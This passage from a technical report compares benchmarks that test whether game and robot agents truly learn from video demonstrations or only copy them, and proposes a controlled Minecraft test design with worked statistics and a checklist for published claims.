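The models failed mainly because they misread their own screen or planned badly, and seldom because they didn't know how the game worked. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the fewest failures in the first two stages but the most in planning, which may be why it finished behind Seed-2.1-Pro.

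The reviewer judged whether each model had used the rules in the clips and, separately, whether it had used the strategies. Rules include what an action does and what ends the game. Strategies include when to act, which target to choose and how much risk to take. The models used the rules successfully in 70% to 84% of runs, but the strategies in only 14% to 32%.

Part of that gap comes from how the reviewer had to judge rules and strategies. A rule counted as carried over if the model understood it, even if the model then mistimed a move, but a strategy counted as a failure if a mistimed move spoiled it. The prompt also presented the clips only as explanations of how the game works, not necessarily as good play, which was a reason not to adopt the player's strategy.

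The judgements don't show where a model's knowledge came from either, so they aren't yet evidence of transfer from the demonstration. A model that already knew ghosts are dangerous in Ms. Pac-Man would get credit for the rule even if it had ignored the clip. Reviewing the no-video runs in the same way would have provided a baseline.

The labels seem reliable. The designers checked 333 of the runs without seeing the reviewer's verdicts, and their judgments matched 95% of those verdicts. This check also matters because the reviewer and the top scorer are both Seed models, so the reviewer could favor it, although the designers didn't tell the reviewer which model had played.

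The human check also found blind copying in 23 of the 333 runs, where the model repeated a particular sequence or rhythm from the clip although its own situation was visibly different. Such copying was GROOT's main fault on Language Table, but here it was much rarer than missing or underusing the demonstrated strategy, which happened in 218 runs. The copying count may be too low, because a run qualified only if the checker could point to the original sequence, the copy and the difference between the situations.

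### Other tests of demonstrations in the prompt

Two benchmarks from 2024 had similar results with older models. *LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo et al., 2024) gave models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 up to 512 expert games and then started them from positions that weren't in the demonstrations. More demonstrations usually made little difference, with exceptions such as Gemini models that steadily improved at walking to a target on a grid. When tested on the same episode that was in the prompt, nearly all the models reproduced the expert's actions well, so they could find and copy the right move but mostly couldn't adapt it. *VideoWebArena* (Jang, Li et al., 2024) tested tutorials for using websites. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 14.9% to 9.9% when it received frames from a tutorial along with a transcript. People's success rate rose from 82.6% to 93.1% with a tutorial, and they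 needed about half as many steps. Jang and colleagues think the video acted as noise. With it, GPT-4o made basic errors such as giving several actions when the prompt asked for one. V-ICAL's models gained more from video than GPT-4o did, but the tasks are too different to tell how much of this is progress.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, had a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, control simulated robot arms directly. Demonstrations from a different layout lowered its overall success rate, based on 340 attempts with a demonstration and 340 without one.

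*Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same model but let it look up parts of the demonstration as it worked, such as the moment when the gripper closes. A separately trained program handled the grasping. The demonstration came from another scene, so the instructions told the model to locate every object again with its own cameras. Success on 120 altered tasks rose from 86.7% to 95.8%. In a separate set of long tasks, looking up clips improved results by up to 12 percentage points, while showing the whole video or selected frames improved them by at most 2. How a demonstration is shown can therefore matter a great deal, and V-ICAL's models got all their clips at once, before the first move.

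Another option is to turn videos into text beforehand. Zhao, Fountas and Wang (*Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?*, 2026) had a model write a kind of textbook from 72 chess tutorials and consult it during play. In 69% of games against the same model without the book, it came out of the opening in a stronger position. However, chess tutorials explain the reasons for each move, while the captions in V-ICAL's clips only name the action.

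## ICLWorld: the same rule replayed, resampled and moved to a new environment

A model that does well on *V-ICAL Bench* may have known the game before it saw the clip. *ICLWorld*, a benchmark released in November 2026, avoids this problem by using invented rules that an agent can learn only from the demonstration. Of its 160 tasks, 110 involve using a computer, for example to send messages or organise files, and 50 involve a simulated robot with two arms. Only a few of the tasks are games, including Minesweeper and 2048, but the benchmark is still useful for judging game agents because it separates copying a demonstration from applying it to a new situation.

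The two strongest of the six models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, could usually apply a rule to new data and in unfamiliar software. The other four did much worse once they could no longer repeat what they had seen. With the robot, all six usually failed, even when they had recognised the rule.

### One task at three levels

In one task, the agent has to clean up three song titles in a music library. A video shows a person doing this in a particular way, such as putting each title in capitals. The agent can look at any frame of the video any number of times. It then edits the titles with a mouse and keyboard, and a program checks the result.

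The designers test agents at up to three levels, which differ in how closely the agent's situation matches the video.

| Level | What the agent has to work with | Result of copying the video exactly |
|---|---|---|
| REPLAY | The library shown in the video | The task succeeds |
| RESAMPLE | The same application with different songs | The agent types the wrong titles |
| RELOCATE | Another music application with its own layout and style | The clicks land in the wrong places |

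RESAMPLE is equivalent to a demonstration from a different level, which Raparthy and colleagues did not test. In Minecraft, a new seed or biome could serve a similar purpose.

The levels measure distance from the demonstration, not from the training data. The designers built all 15 environments and their counterparts themselves, so no model could have been trained in them, and even REPLAY takes place in an unfamiliar application.

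Agents also attempt each task with a written rule instead of a video. A rule such as "put the titles in capitals" applies equally to any songs, so these runs show whether the new songs are inherently harder to work with.

### Three rules for the same goal

Each task has three versions with the same goal and starting situation but different rules. For the song titles, rule A is all capitals, rule B is all lower case, and rule C is only the last letter capitalised. An agent that always uses capitals can satisfy only rule A, and one that always capitalises the first letter of each word satisfies none. The versions work like a wrong-goal control, since only the rule changes.

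In the Minesweeper task, the agent has to open one safe cell on each of several boards. The right cell may be the one with the lowest total of neighbouring clues, the one with the most unopened neighbours, or the one nearest the upper-left corner. Knowing how to play Minesweeper helps an agent find the safe cells, but not choose which one to open.

To check that the tasks depend on the rule, the designers gave three models only the goal. The models succeeded on 3% to 8% of the computer tasks and none of the robot tasks. These successes were lucky guesses. For example, one model opened the first safe cell in reading order, which on all three boards was also the one nearest the corner.

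The same three models then attempted all three versions of each task, with a video for each. The table shows their success rates on 37 computer tasks.

| Model | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 49% | 76% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 30% | 24% | 8% | 8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 30% | 27% | 22% | 16% |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded with all three rules on 38% of the tasks. The most it could have scored was 49%, its success rate with the hardest rule, and it would have scored only about 18% if its successes with the different rules had been unrelated. It was therefore more consistent than it looks when the 38% is compared with its success rate with rule C, which is twice as high. Failing one version also doesn't prove that the agent acted out of habit, because it may have tried to follow the rule and made a mistake.

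Habits seem to matter in some tasks. In 2048, where players slide numbered tiles together, the models did much better with rules that matched common aims, such as getting a high score, than with a rule to keep the largest tile in a corner.

The choice of rule also affects comparisons between models. GPT-6 Astra leads DeepSeek by 19 percentage points with rule A and by 68 with rule C. The designers used only rule C in their main experiment and in the comparison of the three levels, so the gap they report between strong and weak models might be smaller with other rules.

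### From the demonstrated situation to a new one

Only 13 computer tasks allow a direct comparison between REPLAY and RESAMPLE. The table shows average success rates for the two strongest models and the other four.

| Models | Video, REPLAY | Video, RESAMPLE | Text, REPLAY | Text, RESAMPLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 88% | 81% | 85% |
| The other four | 85% | 46% | 58% | 54% |

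Across all six models, success with video fell by 29.5 percentage points when the data changed, while success with text fell by only 1.3. This suggests that the new data itself was hardly more difficult. The most likely explanation is that the weaker models had often repeated the actions in the video without learning the rule. DeepSeek had the largest drop, from 9 of 13 tasks to 2.

At REPLAY, both groups did better with video than with text. With new data, that advantage almost disappeared for the strong models and reversed for the weaker ones. Testing only at REPLAY would therefore make demonstrations seem better than written explanations at teaching a rule.

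The strong models also did slightly worse with video, succeeding in 23 of 26 attempts instead of all 26. This could be due to chance, or they too may have done some copying. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 11 of the 13 tasks (85%) at RESAMPLE.

With only 13 tasks, the size of the overall drop is uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 17 to 44 points. The tasks are also all easy, because REPLAY requires a video of the entire task and the videos for harder computer tasks show only the part that involves the rule.

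Even an agent that doesn't copy may misunderstand a video, because some rules leave little visible evidence. A viewer can see a format rule in the finished titles, but when a player opens one Minesweeper cell per board, several criteria may fit the choice. In the main experiment, across all 160 tasks, models did 4.5 percentage points better with text than with video when the rule was about which items to select, and 9.6 points better when it was about which procedure to follow. There was no clear difference for rules about format, order or arrangement.

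### The same rule in different software

All 37 computer tasks in the smaller set used for these comparisons could also be moved to another application. There, the two strongest models' combined success rate didn't change with video and fell by 2.7 percentage points with text, though Claude Opus 5.5's own rate fell by 8 points with text.

The weaker models improved by about 12 points with either video or text instruction. This suggests that some of the counterpart applications were easier to use, which may have hidden a small loss from transferring the rule. However, within each group of models, results with video and text changed by similar amounts, so there is no sign that the models had tied a rule learned from video to the application where they saw it. For the strong models with video, the confidence interval runs from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 7, which rules out a large loss but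 not a moderate one.

### Recognising a rule and carrying it out

After an agent watches the video and before it acts, the designers ask it a multiple-choice question about the rule. They ask it in a separate copy of the conversation, so answering can't influence the agent's later actions.

GPT-6 Astra answered 97% of the questions about computer tasks correctly and completed 58% of the corresponding runs. For robot tasks, it answered 98% of the questions correctly but completed only 20% of the runs. GLM-5.3-Flash answered every robot question correctly but completed 6% of the runs. These figures cover all three versions of each task, for a total of 51 robot runs per model.

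The questions may overstate how well the models understood the videos, because picking the right answer from a list is easier than working out a rule unaided. The runs with written rules are better evidence that understanding was not the main obstacle for the robot. Across all 50 robot tasks, GPT-6 Astra did no better with the rule in writing (24% success) than with a video (28%).

In one run, GPT-6 Astra had to load four blocks into a box in the order of colours shown in the video. It answered the question correctly and picked up the right block first, but the block didn't settle into place. The agent tried several times to grasp it again, then gave up. GPT-6 Astra gave up in 76% of its failed robot runs. Claude Opus 5.5 more often declared an unfinished task complete, apparently because it had misjudged what the cameras showed.

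The gap is harder to interpret in computer tasks. Many of them take a long series of steps, the rule affects only one step, and a mistake at any step counts as failure. An agent may therefore apply the rule correctly and still fail for an unrelated reason.

Models can fail to act on what they know for reasons other than a lack of physical skill. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) describes a similar gap in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. A model called Jev understood the situation almost perfectly, but its score rose by 16 points when the researchers also supplied the next sub-goal. Giving it more facts didn't have the same effect, so the model seems to have had trouble deciding what to do next.

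*STOCKTAKE* (2026), a test in which agents manage a shop's inventory, measures the effect of such failures by comparing the agent with a reference player that has no more information than the agent does. ICLWorld has only part of this comparison. A person completed every task through the same interface before the benchmark's release, so all the tasks are possible, but there is no human success rate to compare with the 20%.

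### Demonstrations for robots

For the robot tasks, the standard video shows a person's hands moving real objects on a table, while the agent controls robot arms in a simulation. The designers also made simulated videos of the same rules to test whether a demonstration that looked more like the agent's world would help.

On 17 tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded three times with the real videos and four times with the simulated ones. DeepSeek and GLM both succeeded once with each kind. The models failed so often that even a sizeable difference in how well they understood the two kinds of video might not have affected the scores. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence that the models can easily handle the considerable reference shift from the simulation to real videos.

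The three levels are also less informative for the robot. With video, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 5 of 14 tasks at REPLAY, 4 of 15 at RESAMPLE and 2 of 17 at RELOCATE, where the arm, tabletop and physical properties such as friction differed. GPT-6 Astra's success with written rules also declined, from 5 of 14 tasks at REPLAY to 1 of 17 at RELOCATE. Those runs had no video to copy, so the new conditions may simply have made the objects harder to handle.

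Other research has produced conflicting results on whether demonstrations help GPT-6 Astra control a robot. When Zhang and colleagues gave it demonstrations from another layout, its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9% with images and arm positions, and to 12.9% with text. Most of the losses came on tasks the model could sometimes do without demonstrations. It may have copied positions that were wrong for the new layout, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

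Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *RoboICL* by giving the same model recorded robot movements and a selective memory of its own earlier attempts. On three tasks with a real robot, its average progress score rose from 14 out of 100 without a demonstration to 63 with one and 79 with three, even though the objects' positions varied. These recordings showed how to move the arm, which a video of human hands doesn't. The model still seemed to copy the movements it had seen too closely. After three demonstrations of folding a towel, it scored 100 with the same towel, 90 with a new one and 40 with a larger one.

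None of the changes in ICLWorld require the agent to reinterpret the rule itself. *The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) includes a change that does, in a robot test with four levels. If the video shows someone making tea with a tea bag, the robot may have the same tea bag in the same place, the same tea bag elsewhere, loose tea, or only matcha powder, which it has to mix instead of steep. Four models were trained on the tasks before the test. Their average success rates at the four levels were 42%, 42%, 39% and 29%.

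One model, XSkill, fell from 56% to 29% and accounted for about two-thirds of the final drop, so the average makes the pattern look more consistent than it was. The acacia in the running example is closest to the loose tea, because it looks different but provides wood in the same way. A game with no trees, where the player has to trade for wood, would be more like the matcha. Unlike ICLWorld, this test doesn't give the robot conflicting instructions in the same scene, so it is less clear that success depends on the video.

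### When the game doesn't wait

ICLWorld's tasks give an agent time to think. The robot simulation pauses after each short series of movements, and a song title stays where it is while the agent decides what to type. The results are therefore more relevant to puzzles and turn-based games than to arcade games, where an agent may learn the right rule but apply it too late.

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much thinking time lowers agents' success on 30 web tasks and 20 games. Claude Opus 5, an earlier model than the one in ICLWorld, completed 70% of the tasks when the clock stopped while it was thinking and 14% when the clock kept running. The agents had no demonstrations, so the drop reflects time pressure rather than a failure to learn from a video. In the games, people succeeded 72% of the time and the best agent 32%. People acted about every 0.9 seconds on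 average, and the agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds.

Slow computers explain only part of the difference. Tang and colleagues also ran a version in which game time advanced with the amount of text the model generated, regardless of the computer's speed. Claude Opus 5 completed 30% of the tasks when set to reason at length and 44% when set to reason briefly. Longer reasoning had helped it when the clock was stopped. As well as acting quickly, the model has to judge when to act. In a driving game, GPT-6 Astra noticed a gap in the road ahead and clear pavement to the right, but chose to wait for a second and crashed.

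## Designing a test that separates memorisation from transfer

SkillForge couldn't show how much the change of biome reduced GROOT's performance. A test can measure this by pairing clips from each biome with play in each biome, as long as the tester also checks what the agent does when the clip shows a different goal. The test needs more recordings, more runs and some decisions made in advance, but no new technology.

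### What happened to LIBERO scores

A popular robotics benchmark shows what can go wrong without such checks. In LIBERO, a simulated robot arm follows written instructions, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Many models succeed more than 90% of the time, but Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test uses the same tasks as the training. The instruction, scene, objects and goal stay the same, and only the starting positions differ, by too little to notice.

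When Zhou and colleagues moved the objects further or changed the task, success rates fell sharply, in some cases to 0%. A model would reach for the bottle's usual spot even after the team had taken the bottle away. It also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters.

Newer models have the same weakness. *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared how 12 models trained on the ordinary LIBERO tasks performed on LIBERO-PRO. The table shows success rates for three of them.

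| Model | Ordinary LIBERO | Instruction reworded | Objects moved | Task changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 95.5% | 28.2% | 25.3% |
| X-VLA | 98.1% | 96.8% | 0.8% | 6.8% |
| CogACT2 | 99.4% | 98.9% | 32.7% | 33.5% |

CogACT2 did best of the 12 when the objects moved or the task changed, and it still failed about two-thirds of the time.

Practised movements still work when an instruction is reworded, but not when the objects are moved or the task changes. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, recommend reporting results for these two kinds of change separately, because an average can hide a complete failure in one of them. In Minecraft, an agent's practised route to a tree would still work if the demonstration were filmed at dusk instead of noon, but not if the tree were placed behind the agent.

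A model can keep most of its score when the layout or task changes. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning model on LIBERO by trial and error, without demonstrations. It succeeded only 74.4% of the time on the ordinary tasks, but it still succeeded 57.5% of the time when objects swapped places and 57.4% when given a new task in a familiar scene.

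Tang and colleagues give a success rate of 0.75% for π0.5 on changed tasks, while Liang and colleagues give 25.3%. Part of the gap may come from the test software, since Chen, Hou and colleagues fixed how it delivered instructions before their own runs. A tester who changes the goal should therefore log what the agent actually received.

### Stating the claim and auditing the training data

"The agent learns from demonstrations" is too vague to test. A better claim would be that an agent shown a clip of a player getting wood in a forest will get wood in a savanna, and will do so because of the clip. This claim involves both transfer and dependence on the context, and an agent can have either without the other. *In-Context Learning for Robots*, a 2026 survey, also separates the two when it discusses evaluation.

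The tester should also specify how big a change the claim covers. As Luo and colleagues point out, success on unseen levels of one game doesn't establish that an agent can play another. The tester has to decide beforehand whether acacia logs count as success too. If the agent also receives a score, the tester has to specify whether the score or the demonstration takes priority. For example, the GoalCycle3D agent that followed a demonstrator through the wrong order imitated it well but played the game badly.

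The tester next audits the training data. For the running example, the tester looks for play in savannas, for tree-chopping, and for tree-chopping in savannas. The tester also checks which clips were paired with that play, because the test may involve a world shift, a pairing shift or both.

The contractor recordings for VPT come with event logs, so a tester can count how often players broke acacia logs. For web video, somebody has to watch a sample or have a model classify it. Developers of general-purpose models rarely disclose enough about their training data for an audit. In that case the tester can invent rules that no model has seen, as *ICLWorld* does.

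The audit should count separate worlds as well as hours of play. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* and trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game. With small training sets, the agents did far better on training levels than on new ones in almost every game. They needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) reports a similar figure for Procgen, over 10,000 levels, but only about 1,000 for MiniGrid, a set of simpler grid-based tasks.

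Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on levels that always came in the same order. In most games, the agents learned to get through the first several levels. But when the team put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general.

These agents had no reference clips, and a Minecraft seed creates a much larger world than a Procgen level, so 10,000 isn't a target number of Minecraft seeds. Adding worlds also helps only if they contain the variation that was missing. When Chen, Hou and colleagues increased their robot training data from a quarter of the original set to all of it, success with moved objects or changed tasks stayed at least 34 percentage points below success on the ordinary tasks. Likewise, extra Minecraft seeds alone would not remove a pairing shift.

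### Recording the clips and crossing the biomes

The tester needs several clips of each task from each biome, because GROOT's results depend heavily on which clip it gets. The same people should record in both biomes, with the same tool and at the same time of day. Otherwise, a difference between forest and savanna clips could come from the players. The tester should also settle on the clips before the first test run. If the tester tries ten and keeps the one that works best, the result shows how well the agent does with a hand-picked clip. Clips used to try out the software should be left out of the test.

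The test then pairs each clip with play in each biome. Two biomes give four combinations, or cells, and the clip matches the play world in two of them. Every clip should have the same starting points, so that an awkward start next to a cliff affects forest and savanna clips equally. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of pairing to test robots, matching each run that had a disturbance, such as a blurred camera or a delayed command, with an undisturbed run that had the same task and seed.

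If several features of the world change at once, the tester should also test them in every combination. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) tested small networks on 20 unpublished games. Networks that had learned to imitate an expert on a few levels solved 92% of those levels in familiar graphics, but only 13% when the graphics changed. On new levels they solved at most 11%. Someone who tested only new levels in new graphics might have blamed the layouts, although changing the graphics alone was enough to make the networks fail on most levels.

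MineStudio, CraftJarvis' toolkit for training and testing Minecraft agents, already provides the software for a crossed test. Its GROOT example sets the agent's biome with the option "preferred_spawn_biome" and takes the path of the reference video separately, so a short program can run every combination of biome and video. The tester should still check that each run begins in the chosen biome, with a tree the agent can reach in the time available.

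A tester who wants a wider range of tasks could use the generator from MCU. *Towards Evaluating Generalist Agents* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes over 3,000 basic MCU tasks, each defined only by its goal. GPT-4o writes the commands that set up a starting scene, including the weather, the player's inventory and nearby creatures. It revises the scene if a scripted bot can't finish the task within 60 seconds. The team says more than 95% of the tasks are solvable.

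MCU normally generates a fresh scene for each evaluation, which is useful for testing a broad range of abilities. In a crossed test, though, the tester should generate the scenes once and reuse them with every clip. Otherwise the agent might get a better axe with the forest clips than with the savanna clips.

### Controls

An agent that chops every tree it sees could score high in all four cells. The controls below show how well the agent, or a very simple program, can score without taking the goal from the clip.

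| Control | How it works | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | The agent plays without a clip | Habits, remembered layouts and general knowledge of the game |
| Wrong goal | The clip shows a cow hunt, filmed in the same biome | A tree-chopping habit that the clip doesn't override |
| Action replay | A program repeats the button presses from the clip | Success that needs only copied movements |
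| State lookup | A program finds the most similar recorded screen and repeats the action taken there | Success that needs only stored situations and actions |
| Rule in text | The agent gets the goal in words instead of a clip | Copying from the clip, if the agent succeeds with text but not with video |

A tester can easily remove the reference demonstration when testing a general-purpose model, but GROOT always had a goal embedding in training. If GROOT fails with an empty embedding, the cause may be the unfamiliar input. The tester could instead have GROOT's prior network predict an embedding from the agent's own first screen. The agent would then do roughly what players usually do in such a place.

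For the wrong-goal control, every starting scene should contain both a tree and a cow, and the tester should record what happens to each. The chopping clips and the hunting clips can then serve as controls for each other. An agent that hunts when shown a hunting clip is better evidence than one that only stops chopping, because a confusing clip might also make it stop.

RoboTwin-Instr, a robot test in the CogACT2 paper, follows this logic strictly. Within a group of runs, the first camera image is pixel-identical and only the instruction changes, for example from pressing a stapler to lifting it, so Liang and colleagues can rule out the starting scene as the cause of a difference in behaviour. *When Vision Overrides Language*, a robot study from 2026, also gives models new instructions in familiar scenes and counts how often they follow the new instruction and how often they do the original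 task.

The wrong-goal control can underestimate a habit, because an agent chasing a cow has less time to chop trees. Suppose an agent gets wood in 5% of runs with the cow clip and in 60% with no clip. The clip clearly influences the agent, but the agent also often collects wood without instructions, so both controls are worth running.

Action replay requires a record of the player's button presses. If there is only video, VPT's inverse dynamics model can estimate them. The tester should first replay the presses in the original world, from the original start, to check that they still produce wood. If they also do so in many of the savanna runs, the test is too easy, perhaps because the tree is straight ahead again.

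Lehmann used two simple programs of this kind. One found the known starting screen most similar to the current one and replayed its solution, which succeeded in 2.5% of attempts on new levels. The other repeated one action, or alternated between two, until the game ended. The best such pattern succeeded in 3.9% of attempts. Lehmann would have excluded any game in which either program succeeded half the time, but there were none. An equivalent in Minecraft is to walk forward while holding the attack button, which may get wood surprisingly often in a dense forest.

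If replaying the recorded actions fails, the task can't be solved by copying alone, but the agent may still be copying and failing for that reason. The tester has to look at the agent's movements to find out. Zheng and colleagues gave GROOT a clip in which a player walked up to some grass and harvested it. In the test, the grass was at the agent's feet, but GROOT still walked forward and tried to harvest grass there.

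A lookup program for Minecraft has to search for similar screens, because the exact matches that Raparthy and colleagues' hashmap relies on would almost never occur. If the program does as well as the agent, the task doesn't require much more than stored examples. Comparing the agent's performance on seeds from the training data and on new seeds is a more direct test of whether the agent itself remembers layouts.

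Text instructions help to locate a failure. If an agent collects acacia wood when given a text instruction but not when shown the forest clip, it can evidently do the task in the savanna, and the problem is how it interprets the clip. But the agent may be relying on knowledge from pretraining to follow the text, so success with text isn't evidence that it understood the demonstration.

### A worked example with invented numbers

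Suppose a tester runs an agent 100 times in each cell and counts a run as successful if the agent gets wood. All the figures here are invented.

| | Play in forest | Play in savanna |
|---|---|---|
| Forest clip | 80% | 48% |
| Savanna clip | 50% | 72% |

The agent averages 76% when the clip and the play world match, and 49% when they don't:

(80 + 72)/2 − (48 + 50)/2 = 76 − 49 = 27

The mismatch therefore lowers performance by 27 percentage points. Because each biome appears equally often on both sides of the subtraction, the result doesn't depend on whether savannas are harder to play in or whether forest clips are clearer.

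If all the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval extends this far on either side of 27:

1.96 × ½ × √(Σ p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the success rate in a cell, n is the number of runs in it, and the sum covers all four cells. The values of p(1 − p) add up to about 0.86, so 100 runs per cell give a margin of about 9 points. With 10 runs per cell, the margin is about 29 points and the interval would run from −2 to 56, so the mismatch might have no effect. Ten runs per task is common in Minecraft research. Cai and colleagues often used it for GROOT, and Zheng and colleagues used it for each difficulty level in MCU.

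Suppose the tester also does 100 wrong-goal runs in each biome, and the agent gets wood in 21% of them. The right clip raises success from 21% to 76% when the biomes match, a gain of 55 points, but only to 49% when they don't, a gain of 28 points. About half of the clip's benefit therefore remains when the biome changes. The margin of error on this share is about 15 percentage points, again assuming independent runs, so the true share could be roughly 36% to 66%.

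This agent shows some transfer. It gets wood far more often with the wood clip than with the cow clip, even in the other biome, but it does much worse when the scenery in the clip doesn't match the world it is playing in.

The two mismatched cells alone would show none of that. Their rates of 48% and 50% are so close that a tester might conclude that the agent follows clips from either biome equally well. But an agent that got wood in 50% of its forest runs and 48% of its savanna runs, whatever clip it received, would produce the same two figures even though the mismatch hadn't lowered its success rate.

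Using only forest clips would be misleading too. With these clips, success drops by 32 points when the agent moves from the forest to the savanna, but 5 of those points arise because this agent does slightly worse in savannas on average. With savanna clips, success drops by only 22 points when the agent moves to the forest, because its 5-point advantage in forests offsets part of the drop caused by the mismatch.

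Both the loss in points and the share of success that survives are worth reporting, because they can rank agents differently. In LIBERO-MOR, the disturbances made the models AVA-VLA and UniVLA lose 45 and 39 points respectively, yet AVA-VLA kept 52% of its original success rate and UniVLA 50%. Chen, Li and colleagues calculate this share without subtracting a control. In the invented example, their method would give 49/76, or 64%, which is higher than the 51% above because it includes wood the agent would have collected anyway.

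### Runs that share a clip

The 9-point margin is valid only if the runs are independent. If one forest clip shows the tree very clearly, it may help the agent in every run that uses it. Repeating those runs would then give a more precise measure of that clip's effect, but little information about forest clips in general.

Suppose the 100 runs in each cell came from five clips, with 20 runs each. These invented results have the same averages as before.

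| Clip | Play in forest | Play in savanna | Matched minus mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest A | 95% | 35% | 60 |
| Forest B | 65% | 60% | 5 |
| Forest C | 90% | 40% | 50 |
| Forest D | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| Forest E | 80% | 45% | 35 |
| Savanna A | 35% | 85% | 50 |
| Savanna B | 65% | 60% | −5 |
| Savanna C | 40% | 80% | 40 |
| Savanna D | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Savanna E | 50% | 75% | 25 |

A tester who had used only the two A clips would have measured a 55-point drop from the mismatch, while one who had used only the two B clips would have measured no drop. With 100 runs per cell, either tester would have calculated a margin of error of less than 10 points and been confident in the result.

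The simplest solution is to treat each number in the last column as one observation. The ten numbers average 27, with a standard deviation of about 23. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 10 gives a standard error of 7.4. With ten observations, the 95% margin is 2.26 times the standard error, or about 17 points. The 95% range for the average drop is therefore 10 to 44 points, which excludes zero but is much less precise than the first calculation suggested. Recording more clips would improve the estimate more than extra runs with the same ten, which would help only a little.

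Runs that share a seed are not fully independent. *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025) tested a game-playing agent on 32 seeds per game, eight times each, and reported the average over the 256 playthroughs. If the seed alone determined whether the agent won, these would amount to only 32 observations. The effective number is probably between 32 and 256.

Lehmann handled several layers of this kind with a hierarchical bootstrap. The procedure draws a random sample of the games, then of the levels within them, then of the runs, and recalculates the result. After many repetitions, the spread of the results gives the confidence interval. For a Minecraft test, the tester could resample clips and seeds. If the claim is about following demonstrations in general, the tester would also need to resample tasks, since getting wood is only one of them.

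### Deciding what counts as success

When the task is collecting wood, the game's record is the best measure of success. It shows exactly when the agent picked up a log, is easy to check, and applies the same standard whichever clip the agent saw. It is less useful when the method matters or when the goal is subjective, such as building an attractive house.

A tester can also record steps on the way to the goal. *When Vision Overrides Language* scores whether the robot's gripper touches the right object, separately from whether the robot completes the task. In the savanna, the tester could note whether the agent approached a tree, hit it and obtained a log. An agent that reaches the acacia but can't keep its aim on the slanted trunk has probably understood the clip.

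Classifying the failures also helps. Chen, Hou and colleagues examined 381 runs in which π0.5 faced a changed scene or instruction. In 69% of them, the robot carried out a familiar behaviour, usually the original task or another one from its training. It followed the changed request at least approximately in 27%, and moved aimlessly in 4%. Most of the failures were therefore reasonably competent attempts at the wrong task. The results also complicate Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that such models largely ignore instructions, because a changed instruction sometimes led π0.5 to switch to a different task it knew.

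These labels depend on judgement, so Chen, Hou and colleagues had a second person label 117 of the runs. The two people's agreement on whether a run followed a familiar behaviour was 0.78, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is reliable enough to support a difference as large as 69% against 4%, but perhaps not a difference of a few percentage points.

Models can judge videos much more cheaply than people, but their reliability varies by task. MCU has a vision-language model write grading criteria for each task and then score the agent's video. Zheng and colleagues tested how often the model agreed with human judges on which of two videos was better. Agreement averaged 80 out of 100 across types of task, with 100 for survival and exploration, 73 for collecting and 62 for crafting. The paper's headline figure of over 90% is an average across aspects of play such as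 efficiency and use of materials. The model receives only one frame in 30, which may be why it has trouble with crafting, where small details in a menu matter.

In a crossed test, the tester could score the agent by game events wherever they exist and use model judges for open-ended tasks, with people checking a sample. Neither the people nor the model should know which clip the agent received. A judge who knows that the clip showed a cow hunt may interpret a few steps towards a cow as an attempt to hunt it.

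### A checklist for published claims

When a paper reports that an agent follows demonstrations in new worlds, these questions help to determine how much the result shows.

- Had the agent trained in that kind of world, and had its training ever paired it with that kind of reference?
- Would the agent's usual behaviour, or the exact movements in the clip, also have succeeded?
- Is there a comparison with references from the agent's own world, using the same tasks and starting points?
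- What did the agent do from the same start when the reference showed a different goal?
- How many references were there for each task, and did the team choose them before seeing any results?
- Does the margin of error account for runs that share a reference or a seed?
- Is the main figure a success rate, a relative improvement or a judge's preference?
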